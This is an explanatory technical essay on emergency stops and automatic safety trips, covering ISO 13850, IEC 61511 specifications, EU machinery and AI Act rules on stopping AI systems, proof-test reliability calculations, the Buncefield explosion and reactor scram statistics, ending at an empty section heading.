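A manufacturer can choose the thresholds for calling an operator, but it has less freedom with the stops that protect people. International standards describe how an emergency stop must behave and what a process plant must record about each automatic trip. The European Union has made many similar requirements law, and in July 2026 it changed the part on artificial intelligence.

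### The emergency stop, clause by clause

The 2015 edition of ISO 13850, the international design standard for emergency stops, covers all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. Its general requirements fill about a page and include few reasons, but readers can infer most of the missing ones from how people act in an emergency.

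A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. Someone whose sleeve has caught in a conveyor may have only one free hand and no time to confirm a choice on a screen. Requiring only one action makes accidental stops more likely, but designers can reduce them with a raised shroud around the button.

The stop must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode. People are often closest to the moving parts when cleaning a machine or setting it up, so a button that worked only in automatic mode would fail when they most needed it. But the stop must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. For example, cutting all power to a machine that has closed on someone's hand might keep it closed.

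The stop then holds until someone resets it by hand, and no start command may take effect on the stopped equipment before then. Otherwise a program waiting for its next signal could restart the machine while a colleague was still freeing the injured worker. Resetting the stop means releasing the button itself, so someone has to go to where it was pressed.

Releasing an emergency stop button must not start the machine. It only allows someone to start it with a separate command. On a long line, the person who releases the button may not be able to see whether everyone at the far end is clear. ISO says an emergency stop doesn't count as protection against an unexpected start, so a worker who enters a robot cell still needs lockout.

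The standard also forbids using the emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other safety functions. An emergency stop button works only if somebody notices the danger and presses it in time. At the standard arm speed of 2,000 millimetres a second, a hand 400 millimetres from a blade touches it in a fifth of a second, before anyone could press the button.

Some equipment has to stay powered during the stop so that other safety functions keep working. ISO's examples are brakes and magnetic chucks, which hold a steel workpiece in place during machining. If the stop released the chuck while a grinding wheel was still turning, the wheel could throw the workpiece. More generally, the stop must end dangerous movement without creating new hazards or needing any further action. The designer therefore has to choose the braking rate, the stop category and any shutdown sequence in advance.

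Finally, people must be able to decide to press the button without considering the consequences. A worker who has to wonder whether the stop will drop a load is likely to hesitate. The designer, who has months to think about it, must work that out beforehand. This rule is hard to meet in plants where a stop can do harm. In the heat-producing reactor described earlier, a button that shut off everything would break the rule, because the operator would first have to work out whether the vessel still needed cooling. A button that closed the feed and left the cooling on would avoid that problem.

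### What a process plant has to write down

A person has to trigger an emergency stop, but a process plant also needs trips that start automatically. IEC 61511 requires these trips to have a safety requirements specification, which states what each protective function must do. Engineers use it to choose the equipment, write the software and test the result.

Suppose a tank of flammable solvent overflows at 400 centimetres. The ordinary controller is supposed to stop filling at 350, and at full flow the level rises by half a centimetre a second. A short specification for a high-level trip might look like this:

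| Item | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tank overflows and the solvent catches fire |
| Safe state | Inlet valve closed and feed pump off |
| Trip point | 380 cm, on a level sensor that the ordinary controller doesn't use |
| Response time | Inflow ends within 20 seconds of the level reaching 380 cm |
| Reset | By hand, once the level is below 350 cm; filling then needs a separate start command |
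| Bypass | For tests and repairs only, with the shift manager's signature, for up to two hours, and with no filling |
| Loss of power | A spring closes the valve, and the pump stops |
| Loss of sensor signal | The system trips as if the tank were full |
| Manual shutdown | A button in the control room closes the valve and stops the pump |

The response time is based on the process safety time, which is the 100 seconds between the controller failing to stop filling at 350 centimetres and the tank overflowing. The level reaches the trip point after 60 seconds, which leaves 40 seconds before the tank overflows. A response of 20 seconds lets the level rise by at most another 10 centimetres, to 390, and leaves another 20 seconds as a margin for a sensor that reads a little low or a valve that sticks.

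The same 40 seconds are the reason for the bypass rule. If a plant kept filling during a repair and had someone watch the gauge, that person would have less than a minute to notice the level, understand it and act. A plant that can't stop filling for two hours should install a second sensor.

Vague entries leave these decisions to whoever writes the software. If the specification said only "close the valve at high level", the programmer might let the valve reopen when the level fell. The valve could then open and close around 380 centimetres all night, and nobody would find out that the ordinary controller had failed.

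Tripping on a lost sensor signal is fail-safe, but it also means that a loose wire halts the filling. The full specification therefore includes the highest acceptable rate of false trips. It also includes how often the plant expects to need the function, how often to test it, and its integrity level, a grade for how reliable it must be. Finally, it identifies any safe states that would be dangerous if they occurred together. For example, one vessel may be able to vent safely to a flare, but ten venting at once could overload the flare.

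### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) replaces its 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. An annex to the regulation sets out safety requirements that bind manufacturers who put machines on the EU market (European Union, 2026). Dealers may still sell machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before that date.

The rules on emergency stops closely match ISO 13850 on operating modes, resets and the role of other safeguards. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment if it could be dangerous to leave it running.

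The rules are less strict for ordinary stops. A machine in automatic mode may restart without anyone's intervention, provided this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. The bottle line could resume by itself after a gap in the supply of bottles, but a robot could not lawfully be designed to restart by itself while a worker is inside its fence.

The regulation also limits how a manufacturer may design a bypass. If a machine has to run with a guard open, such as during adjustment, selecting that mode must disable all other modes. Dangerous parts may then move only while a person holds a control and only in reduced-risk conditions, and touching a sensor must not start them. If the manufacturer can't meet all these conditions at once, it has to protect the worker another way.

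A power or network failure must not create a hazard or prevent a stop that someone has already ordered. For example, a robot that receives a stop command over a wireless link must still stop if the link then fails.

Manufacturers must reduce operators' stress and fatigue as far as possible, partly by "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This legal requirement fits Bainbridge's point that people can watch effectively for only about half an hour. A machine whose safety depends on someone watching a screen for a whole shift would be hard to defend under this rule.

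### Machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to set the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a robot that learns a quicker way to stack boxes must still stay as far from people as its safety limit requires.

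Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be correctable at all times so that it remains safe. If software carries out its safety functions, the system must also record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. The only stated use of these records is to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. They could help an inspector after an accident, but the rule gives the injured worker no right to see them.

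According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. The annexes don't define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer might argue that the term excludes a model that stopped learning before sale, even though such a model can make the same mistakes as one still learning.

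### Machines that drive themselves

Suppose the bottling plant uses driverless trucks to move pallets. The regulation requires these trucks either to work in an enclosed, protected zone or to carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. The truck must perform its safety functions by itself even when a remote supervisor gives it orders, so the supervisor can't order it to drive into someone.

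Where remote supervision is relevant, the supervisor may only stop the truck, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The truck must alert the supervisor when something dangerous or unforeseen needs their attention, and it must not be able to run if the supervisory function is inactive. This last requirement is stricter than many escalation rules, which let a machine continue when nobody is available to answer.

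The wording allows the supervisor's actions, apparently including a stop, only when the supervisor can see the truck's working area directly or indirectly and the truck's protective devices are operational. If the video link failed, a supervisor who pressed stop might therefore get no response. The safer design is for the truck to stop by itself when the view is lost.

The regulation specifies such a response for machines that a driver steers by remote control. These machines must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if they detect a fault in a safety-related part, or if an expected validation signal doesn't arrive in time. For example, if the control unit sent that signal every half second, two missed signals could trigger the stop.

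### The AI Act's stop button

The EU's 2024 AI Act treats stopping as part of human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Under paragraph 4(e), the people overseeing a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to intervene or to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

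Article 14 omits the detail that ISO 13850 gives on resets, restarts and operating modes. Even with a stop button, a person would be too slow to protect the bottle line.

Article 14 does not yet apply, and when it does, it will not apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems do not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the European Commission must use a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those rules, including Article 14. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

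| Period | Main safety law for an AI safety component in a new machine |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC |
| From 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour |
| By 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation with the Commission's added AI requirements |

The same regulation clarified which AI systems count as safety components. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only to optimise performance or to check quality in ways unrelated to safety does not have a safety function. A camera that detects crooked labels is therefore not a safety component, but one that detects a hand in the filler is. A camera that detects glass chips is harder to classify, because its supplier may call it quality control even though someone could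 swallow glass if it fails.

### What binds a manufacturer meanwhile

Until the delegated act applies, a manufacturer must still assess and reduce the risks of its AI under machinery law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational safety in Europe, stresses that the essential safety requirements still apply in full even though the regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet. The EU recognises a harmonised standard as a way to meet a legal requirement, so if a manufacturer follows one, its machine is presumed to comply.

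For now, manufacturers may choose to use harmonised standards or common specifications written for the AI Act to gain this presumption under the Machinery Regulation. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), lawyers who analysed the provisional text in May, advise manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear. To limit their liability, manufacturers should also consider the state of science and technology.

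The maker of a machine-learning system that brakes a truck would be wise to design for Article 14 now, because it would have to redesign the product in 2028 if it left out a way for a person to halt the truck safely. An emergency stop that meets ISO 13850 should cover much of the requirement, but a supervisor also has to understand the system well enough to know when to use the stop.

### For and against the change

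The case for moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach is that manufacturers would otherwise face two sets of rules for one product. The European Union cites possible overlaps and the special nature of machinery. In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies and an interested party, welcomes the end of double conformity assessment and claims that this saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year.

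VDMA, Germany's association of machinery makers, also pressed for the change. In plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, the association's deputy executive director, Hartmut Rauen, complains of "burdensome double regulation". But VDMA told lawmakers that it would rather keep the original rules than accept a halfway solution that created more confusion.

Trade unions dispute that there was much duplication to remove. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, asked for evidence that the old arrangement burdened manufacturers disproportionately, and warned of "dangerous loopholes". There is some support for the unions' view in a recital of the amending regulation, which states that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them" and already lets companies combine the two sets of checks.

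The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) makes the fullest objection, in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*. ETUC imagines a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. ETUC argues that the change leaves such systems without equivalent AI-specific rules until 2028. Voluntary use of AI Act standards doesn't solve this, because a standard can only explain how to meet an existing legal requirement.

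The July regulation also postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for the products that stayed in Section A, to 2 August 2028. This weakens the objection about timing, because leaving machinery there would not by itself have brought the protection forward. The Machinery Regulation also requires records and outside assessment for the forklift from January 2027 if its brake counts as self-evolving. However, ETUC wants workers' safety representatives to be able to trace a failure, and records kept for the authorities don't guarantee that.

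ETUC's argument about certainty is stronger. Previously, the AI Act's text would have applied automatically on a fixed date. Now the Commission has to write new requirements, and either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block them. The Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but nobody can check whether it has done so until it publishes the text.

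AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* raises a separate concern that machinery law was written for physical safety and may miss AI's effects on the pace and allocation of work. The Machinery Regulation does direct designers to avoid a machine-determined work rate. That helps workers who have to keep up with a robot, but it doesn't cover software that assigns shifts.

### The United States

US federal law puts the main duty on the employer who uses a machine, while the EU's Machinery Regulation puts it on the manufacturer. OSHA has no standard specifically for industrial robots, so it relies on general rules about machine guarding and lockout, and on the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. Its rules for some equipment are more specific; for example, a mechanical power press must have a red stop control that overrides every other control.

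The main American robot standard is ANSI/A3 R15.06. The Association for Advancing Automation, an industry group, revised it in 2025 to adopt ISO 10218, the international robot standard. Both R15.06 and the government's guidance on AI in industrial control are voluntary. However, OSHA can cite a voluntary standard as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard, and a customer can make the standard binding by writing it into a purchase contract.

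A robot maker that sells in both the EU and the United States will probably build one emergency stop that meets the international standards. The rules differ more for a safety function that learns. The EU will require an outside assessment before the maker can sell it, but in the United States the factory that buys it may have to check for itself that it works.

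## How reliable must a stop be, and how is it tested?

An automated bottle inspector makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so staff have many chances to notice if it fails. The high-level trip on a solvent tank may not have to act for ten years. If its valve seizes in the second year, filling continues normally and nothing changes in the control room. Unless someone tests the valve, staff won't discover the fault until the tank overflows.

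HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* distinguishes between safe faults in a protective system, which can cause a spurious trip, and dangerous faults, which may prevent the system from operating when needed. People usually notice a safe fault quickly because production halts. Built-in diagnostics reveal some dangerous faults, such as a broken wire. The others stay hidden until a test or an accident, and the chance that one is present grows with time.

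### Probability of failure on demand

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective function doesn't work when the plant needs it. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety functions, uses this probability to define four safety integrity levels. *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) gives the ranges for low-demand functions, which a plant needs no more than about once a year.

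| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A light curtain that stops a press a hundred times a shift needs a different measure, the rate of dangerous failures per hour. If the curtain failed, somebody would probably reach through it long before the next yearly test.

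For a low-demand function, the probability depends on how often hidden faults arise and how long they last. Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous faults and *T* the interval between proof tests. If λ is constant, the chance that a fault is present at time *t* after a test is:

1 − e^(−λ*t*) ≈ λ*t*

The approximation is good as long as λ*t* is below about 0.1. The chance climbs from zero after one test to λ*T* just before the next, when the test and any repair bring it back to zero. The average is half the peak:

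average probability of failure on demand = (1/*T*) × ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2

Suppose the sensor, logic and valve of the tank trip together develop hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one in 57 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so the results are:

- With a test every year, 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 = about 0.009, which is level 2.
- With a test every three years, 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 26,280 ÷ 2 = about 0.026, which is level 1.

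If the ordinary controller fails to stop filling once every ten years, the tank would overflow about once in 1,140 years with yearly tests and about once in 380 years with the longer interval. Testing less often lowers the stop by one integrity level, even though the equipment is unchanged.

The yearly result is close to the limit. The average reaches 0.01 if the interval grows to 10,000 hours, so a test seven weeks late takes the trip out of level 2. The chance of a hidden fault also rises during the year, passing 0.01 after about seven months and reaching 0.0175 on the last day.

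The value of λ is uncertain. The 61508 Association's *Effects of Proof Testing* (2024) warns that failure rates for similar components can vary by a factor of three in either direction, depending on where a plant installs them. For the tank trip, this would put the yearly result between 0.003 and 0.026. The calculated 0.009 is therefore weak evidence for level 2 until the plant has records of what its tests find. A low figure alone isn't enough for level 2, because the standard also requires a minimum of redundancy and controls against design errors.

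### One sensor, two or three

Extra sensors can lower the probability that a stop fails when it is needed. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either of two sensors can shut down the plant. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, at least two of the three sensors must signal for a shutdown.

If hidden faults in the tank trip arise at 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour in the level sensor, and at the same rate in the logic and valve combined, then with a yearly test a single sensor's probability of failure on demand is λ*T*/2, or 0.0044.

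A one-out-of-two pair misses a high level only if both sensors have failed. At time *t*, the chance of this is (λ*t*)², which averages λ²*T*²/3 over the interval. This is a third more than the square of one sensor's average, because the chance of having failed is highest for both sensors at the same time, just before the test. A two-out-of-three group fails when any two of its sensors have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the average probability is three times that of a single pair, or λ²*T*².

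False stops follow the opposite pattern. If one sensor wrongly signals a trip at a rate of *s*, two sensors that can each trip the plant cause false stops at a rate of 2*s*. A two-out-of-three group stops falsely only if a second sensor wrongly signals a trip before anyone repairs the first. Any of the three sensors can go first, and either of the other two can follow within the repair time *R*, so the rate is 3*s* × 2*s* × *R*, or 6*s*²*R*. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) derives these rates for many arrangements.

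The table assumes that each sensor wrongly calls for a trip once in 20 years and that a repair takes three days.

| Sensors | Probability of failure on demand | With a yearly test | False-stop rate | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | λ*T*/2 | 0.0044 | *s* | 20 years |
| One-out-of-two | λ²*T*²/3 | 0.000026 | 2*s* | 10 years |
| Two-out-of-three | λ²*T*² | 0.000077 | 6*s*²*R* | 8,100 years |

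Two-out-of-three is the less safe of the two larger arrangements on paper, but the 61508 Association says engineers commonly choose it because it reduces false stops and lets the system compare readings. Fewer false stops also help safety. Ye notes that frequent false stops undermine operators' trust, which may lead them to bypass the stop function, and that every restart is another chance for human error.

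### Faults that sensors share

The gains in the table depend on the sensors failing independently. In practice, the same dirt can block all three, or a technician can set all three wrongly in one afternoon. Engineers allow for this with a factor β, the share of a sensor's faults that strike the others too. The formula for a one-out-of-two pair then becomes:

(1 − β)²λ²*T*²/3 + βλ*T*/2

The second term is the failure probability of a single sensor multiplied by β. It doesn't shrink when the plant adds more sensors of the same kind.

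Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations to estimate β. They suggest 15 percent for process transmitters, the type of sensor in this example, and 12 percent for shutdown valves. A 2013 data handbook had put the figures at 6 and 5 percent. The new figures are rough averages, because results differed widely between installations and some had no shared failures in certain types of equipment.

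| Sensors, with a yearly test | No shared faults | β = 6% | β = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.000026 | 0.00029 | 0.00068 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.000077 | 0.00033 | 0.00071 |

At 15 percent, a second sensor makes failing to detect the high level about six times less likely, rather than 170 times. The two larger arrangements also become almost equally safe, which strengthens the case for two-out-of-three.

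Installing three level sensors lowers the trip's total only from 0.0088 to about 0.0051, which is still level 2, because the logic and the valve still contribute 0.0044. A plant that wanted level 3 would have to add a second valve before adding a fourth sensor.

A plant can choose sensors that work on different principles and also test them on different dates. Staggering the tests makes the sensors less likely to have failed at the same time, and a fault in one gives the plant a reason to check the others immediately. The 61508 Association calculates that, ignoring shared faults, evenly staggered tests lower the failure probability of a one-out-of-two pair from λ²*T*²/3 to 5λ²*T*²/24, but notes that plants would very rarely test sensors in rotation.

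### Why the trip has its own logic

A fault that the trip shares with the production controller is worse than one that two sensors share, because a controller failure is often the reason the trip is needed. Suppose the tank's controller and trip run on the same processor, and one in ten controller failures also disables the trip. If the controller fails once every ten years, the tank would overflow about once in 93 years, compared with once in 1,140 years if the trip were separate. Even if the trip's own parts never failed, the tank would still overflow about once in 100 years with the shared processor.

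American chemical engineers define a protective system as a "separate and independent combination" of sensors, logic and valves or other final elements, as quoted in Operations Engineer's *Testing of safety systems*. Separation also protects the trip from routine changes. Production engineers may adjust the filling program every week. If the trip were part of that program, each adjustment could alter the trip and would require a new test. Separate logic can be short, and the plant can restrict who may change it.

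Keeping the trip separate from the controller means more equipment to buy and maintain. The trip's sensor can still send its reading to the control room, provided no signal from the controller can change the trip. If the two level readings differ, operators will know that one is wrong.

### Tests before production starts

The first test is a review on paper. Someone who didn't write the safety requirements specification compares it with the list of hazards and looks for gaps and contradictions. For example, the reviewer might notice that the specification calls for closing the inlet valve but leaves the pump running against it. The review can't reveal faulty parts or hazards missing from the list.

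In a factory acceptance test, the supplier connects the finished logic to simulated signals before shipping it. For the tank trip, engineers would raise the simulated level to 380 centimetres and check that the logic sends the command to close the valve. They would then lower the level and confirm that the command stays on until someone resets the trip. The test finds programming errors while they are easy to correct, but it can't show that the real sensor and valve work, because they aren't connected.

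The site acceptance test repeats the exercise on the installed equipment, from sensor to valve. It finds crossed wires, valves fitted backwards and unconnected buttons. Test conditions may still differ from production. For example, if the engineers fill the tank with water, they won't discover that a float sits lower in the lighter solvent and reads too low.

Someone also has to measure a machine's stopping time, because if it were even a few hundredths of a second longer than the designer expected, the light curtain would be too close to the hazard. Several measurements with a heavy load and a warm brake are more useful than a single one with no load and a cold brake. The plant has to repeat them because they don't account for later wear.

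Engineers inject faults to see how the system behaves when its own parts fail. They unplug a sensor, cut the air supply, halt the processor or hold a signal constant. Holding a signal constant often reveals the most. The specification requires the plant to trip when the tank's level sensor is unplugged, but a signal frozen at 200 centimetres looks normal and may produce no response. If the plant doesn't respond, the team knows it needs a second sensor or a check for readings that don't move while the pump is running. The method covers only faults that somebody thought of, and there are soon too many combinations to try, since even 20 single faults make 190 pairs.

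### Tests during operation

A proof test looks for hidden faults so that the plant can repair them. The best version creates the real condition, such as a high level, and follows the response until the valve has closed. Green and Bell want the written procedure to state the trip point and its tolerance, the expected response time and what counts as a pass. They also want technicians to record the equipment's condition both as they found it and as they left it. The first record matters because if a technician cleans a sticky valve before testing it, the valve passes and the evidence that it would have failed is lost.

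Few tests find everything. HSE gives several reasons: some components can't survive a test, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, some can't undergo the usual test while the process is running, and some tests would expose workers to other dangers. A test may also overlook particular faults, such as a valve that closes but still leaks. If *c* is the share of hidden faults that the regular test reveals, and a thorough overhaul finds the rest at a longer interval *T*₂, the average becomes:

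*c* × λ*T*/2 + (1 − *c*) × λ*T*₂/2

If a yearly test reveals 90 percent of the tank trip's faults and the trip is overhauled every ten years, the average probability that it fails on demand is 0.0166. The trip then meets only safety integrity level 1, even though the plant has never missed a test.

Partial-stroke tests help where closing a valve fully would halt production. The system moves the valve perhaps a tenth of the way and back while production continues. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would close completely or seal. If the valve accounts for 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ faults an hour and a monthly partial stroke reveals 60 percent of them, its share of the failure probability falls from 0.0039 to 0.0018. The 60 percent is an assumption that the plant's operators would have to justify for their own valve. A valve that moves too far during the test can also halt production.

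Production stops need tests too, although many don't reduce a safety risk enough to reach level 1. Wood notes in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* that very little guidance exists for systems that reduce risk by less than a factor of ten but still help to keep a plant safe. The owner of a bottle line can use λ*T*/2 to choose a test interval, with the cost of escaped bottles as the harm.

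If the stop depends on people, the plant has to test them too. In a drill, someone triggers the alert without warning and records who receives it, what they do and how long they take. This can reveal an outdated phone number, or an operator who thinks stopping the line requires the manager's consent. At Knight Capital, one drill would probably have shown that nobody read the e-mails. In some drills the first responder should stay silent, to check that the next person gets the call and that the line stops by default.

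A drill can't reproduce the stress of a real emergency or an hour of competing alarms, and staff behave differently once they realise it is a drill. Drills also yield little data. As with the test bottles, showing that the response works at least nine times in ten takes 29 successes in a row, so a plant that holds four drills a year would need over seven years.

### The switch at Buncefield

In December 2005, an overfilled petrol tank caused an explosion at Buncefield, an oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The COMAH Competent Authority, made up of the two agencies that jointly regulate major hazards in England and Wales, published the official account of the causes, *Buncefield*, in 2011.

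A pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol on the night of 10 December. At 3:05 the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck, so the control room screen showed a constant level while the petrol kept rising. The three high-level alarms used the same gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch, set higher, should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm, but it didn't respond either. Petrol was spilling from the roof by 5:37, and over 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, just after 6:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

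To test the switch, a technician raised a lever to imitate a full tank, watched the alarm circuit respond, and then returned the lever to horizontal, where a padlock was meant to hold it. The same model could also detect low levels, and technicians tested it for that use by lowering the lever. On a high-level switch, the lowered position served no purpose and disabled the switch.

The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, hadn't made clear how important the padlock was. Staff at the installer, Motherwell Control Systems, seem to have thought it only prevented tampering, and they installed the switch without it. Without the padlock, the lever could be left down or fall after a test, so the switch could pass and be useless minutes later. It would probably have passed the next test too, because that began with raising the lever.

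The formula λ*T*/2 leaves out this kind of failure because it assumes the system works after every test. If *q* is the chance that a test leaves the function disabled, the probability of failure on demand is roughly λ*T*/2 + *q*. If technicians make this mistake once in 50 tests, the total for the tank trip with yearly tests rises from 0.009 to 0.029. More frequent testing would reduce the first term but leave *q* unchanged. A second person checking the lever's position would help, and a design that made the mistake impossible would be better still. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal.

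The separate switch was also relied on more often than its designers would have expected. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 a year. Most of these failures didn't bring the tank close to overflowing, but each temporarily removed the ordinary protection. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and the 14 failures were missing from the site's defect log. Operators whose calculations assume one demand on the switch in ten years need to know when the ordinary controls have become that unreliable.

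A simpler test would have found another fault. The tank screens had a red emergency stop button meant to close all the valves beside the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, several supervisors didn't know this, and Motherwell never tested it. The valves might have taken several minutes to close, but the tank didn't overflow until two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. Someone would still have had to realise that the tank was too full.

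### When the monitor is a learned model

A camera at the bottle filler might use a learned model to stop the machine when it detects a hand. The camera, cable and processor can break like any other parts, and the tests above work for them. But the model doesn't wear out, so if it can't recognise a hand in a wet blue glove, it hasn't been able to since installation. It would pass a yearly proof test with a bare hand every time, and λ*T*/2 would not measure this risk.

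Engineers can list most of the ways a valve may fail, such as sticking, closing slowly or leaking. They have no complete list for the model, because nobody can predict which combinations of glove, light and splashing water will make it fail. Fault injection therefore means searching for images that cause a failure, and finding none may only mean that the team looked in the wrong place.

The alternative is to estimate the miss rate from trials. The model has to detect 299 hands without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100, the upper limit of level 2. The limit for level 3 requires 2,995. The cases must be independent and typical of what happens at the machine, so 299 video frames of the same hand count as little more than one. Sun and colleagues suggest that their robot monitor's accuracy satisfies SIL 2, but their test states have the same problem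 because they came from a few dozen runs.

Even a large, well-run trial can miss rare conditions. If one hand in 1,000 wears a wet blue glove, a random sample of 299 hands will contain no such glove about three times out of four. A model that misses every hand in a wet blue glove, and no others, has an overall miss rate of one in 1,000, which may look acceptable. But if the gloves belong to the night cleaner, the model never protects that person. Testers therefore have to seek out unusual cases and report them separately.

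The result also goes out of date when the lighting, the gloves or the bottles change, even if the model stays the same. A plant can present a varied set of test hands every week, but it has no established failure rate for calculating how often it should test. Retraining may fix the known misses and introduce others, so the new version has to go through the trials again. A second copy of the model would miss the same hands, so β would be close to 100 percent for this kind of fault.

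A safer arrangement keeps the light curtain and also uses the camera to stop the filler earlier. The camera can then prevent some needless risks, while the plant relies on the curtain's protection in its calculations.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI, including this arrangement. The other two are AI inside a safety function, such as a camera without the curtain, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The document describes the properties and risk factors of such systems and the available methods. As a technical report, it gives manufacturers information but sets no requirements that they could claim to meet.

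Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI says the scope remains the same and includes details specific to machine learning and how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. Comments on the committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, and a draft at that stage can still change.

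A manufacturer that keeps the curtain can already justify it under IEC 61508, because it fails in ordinary ways. If the camera were the only protection for a hand in the filler, the manufacturer would have to justify its own choice of how many trials to run and when to repeat them, at least until the requirements are final.

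## How have automatic stops performed in service?

Decades of service records for conventional stops can be compared with the calculations. Nuclear power has some of the most regular public statistics on stops that happened. The best evidence on stops that would have failed if needed comes from the maintenance records of oil and gas plants.

### Reactor trips

The nuclear industry calls a rapid reactor shutdown a scram, whether a protective system or an operator starts it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tracks unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours, which are hours when the reactor's chain reaction is running. Seven thousand hours is about 80 percent of a year. Plants report their figures every quarter, and the NRC checks them through inspections.

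rate = unplanned scrams × 7,000 ÷ critical hours

A reactor that ran for 8,000 hours in the past year and had two unplanned scrams would score 1.75. With four scrams, it would score 3.5 and exceed the first of the three thresholds (3, 6 and 25) in NRC's *Performance Indicators*. Exceeding a threshold brings closer oversight.

In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor had several scrams a year. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally, lists 760 across the country from 2011 through 2025, or about 51 a year. If an average of 97 reactors each ran for 8,000 hours a year, the rate was a little under 0.5 per 7,000 hours, or about one scram per reactor every two years. This estimate is rough, but even a large error would leave a big improvement since the early 1980s.

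Much of the improvement came from ordinary engineering. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators worked harder to find the cause of each scram and share what they learned. They also looked for single components, often in the feedwater and turbine systems, whose failure could trip the reactor. Ten such components, each failing once in 20 years, would cause a trip every two years. Requiring two out of three signals to agree before the reactor trips removes most of those trips.

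Operators also compare their plants with others. According to NucNet, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) collects about 60 indicators every quarter, including some that show whether maintenance backlogs are growing. By the end of 2025, it was monitoring more than 400 reactors this way, as well as visiting each one every four years. A plant with a worsening trend can ask for help before WANO's next visit.

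Scram statistics don't all count the same events. The NRC's indicator includes manual scrams, while the *2025 Nuclear Benchmarking Report* (2025) from Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, has a measure that counts only automatic trips. If an operator presses the scram button a few seconds before the automatic trip, the second measure improves even though the reactor shuts down either way. Operators started 315 of the 779 scrams in NukeWorker's tally, so the difference is substantial. The NRC also publishes a scram dashboard whose totals can differ from its official indicator, partly because the reports don't always make clear whether the reactor was critical or how far in advance the operator had planned the shutdown.

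A low scram rate means production is rarely interrupted, but it is weak evidence that the protective system would work, because a reactor whose trip system had failed completely would have no automatic scrams. Operators have a strong commercial reason to reduce the rate, because reactors have taken an average of 11 days to return to full power over the past five years, according to NukeWorker's calculations. They could reduce it by fixing faulty equipment or by moving the trip limits further from normal operation, and the rate alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

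### Hidden faults in oil and gas plants

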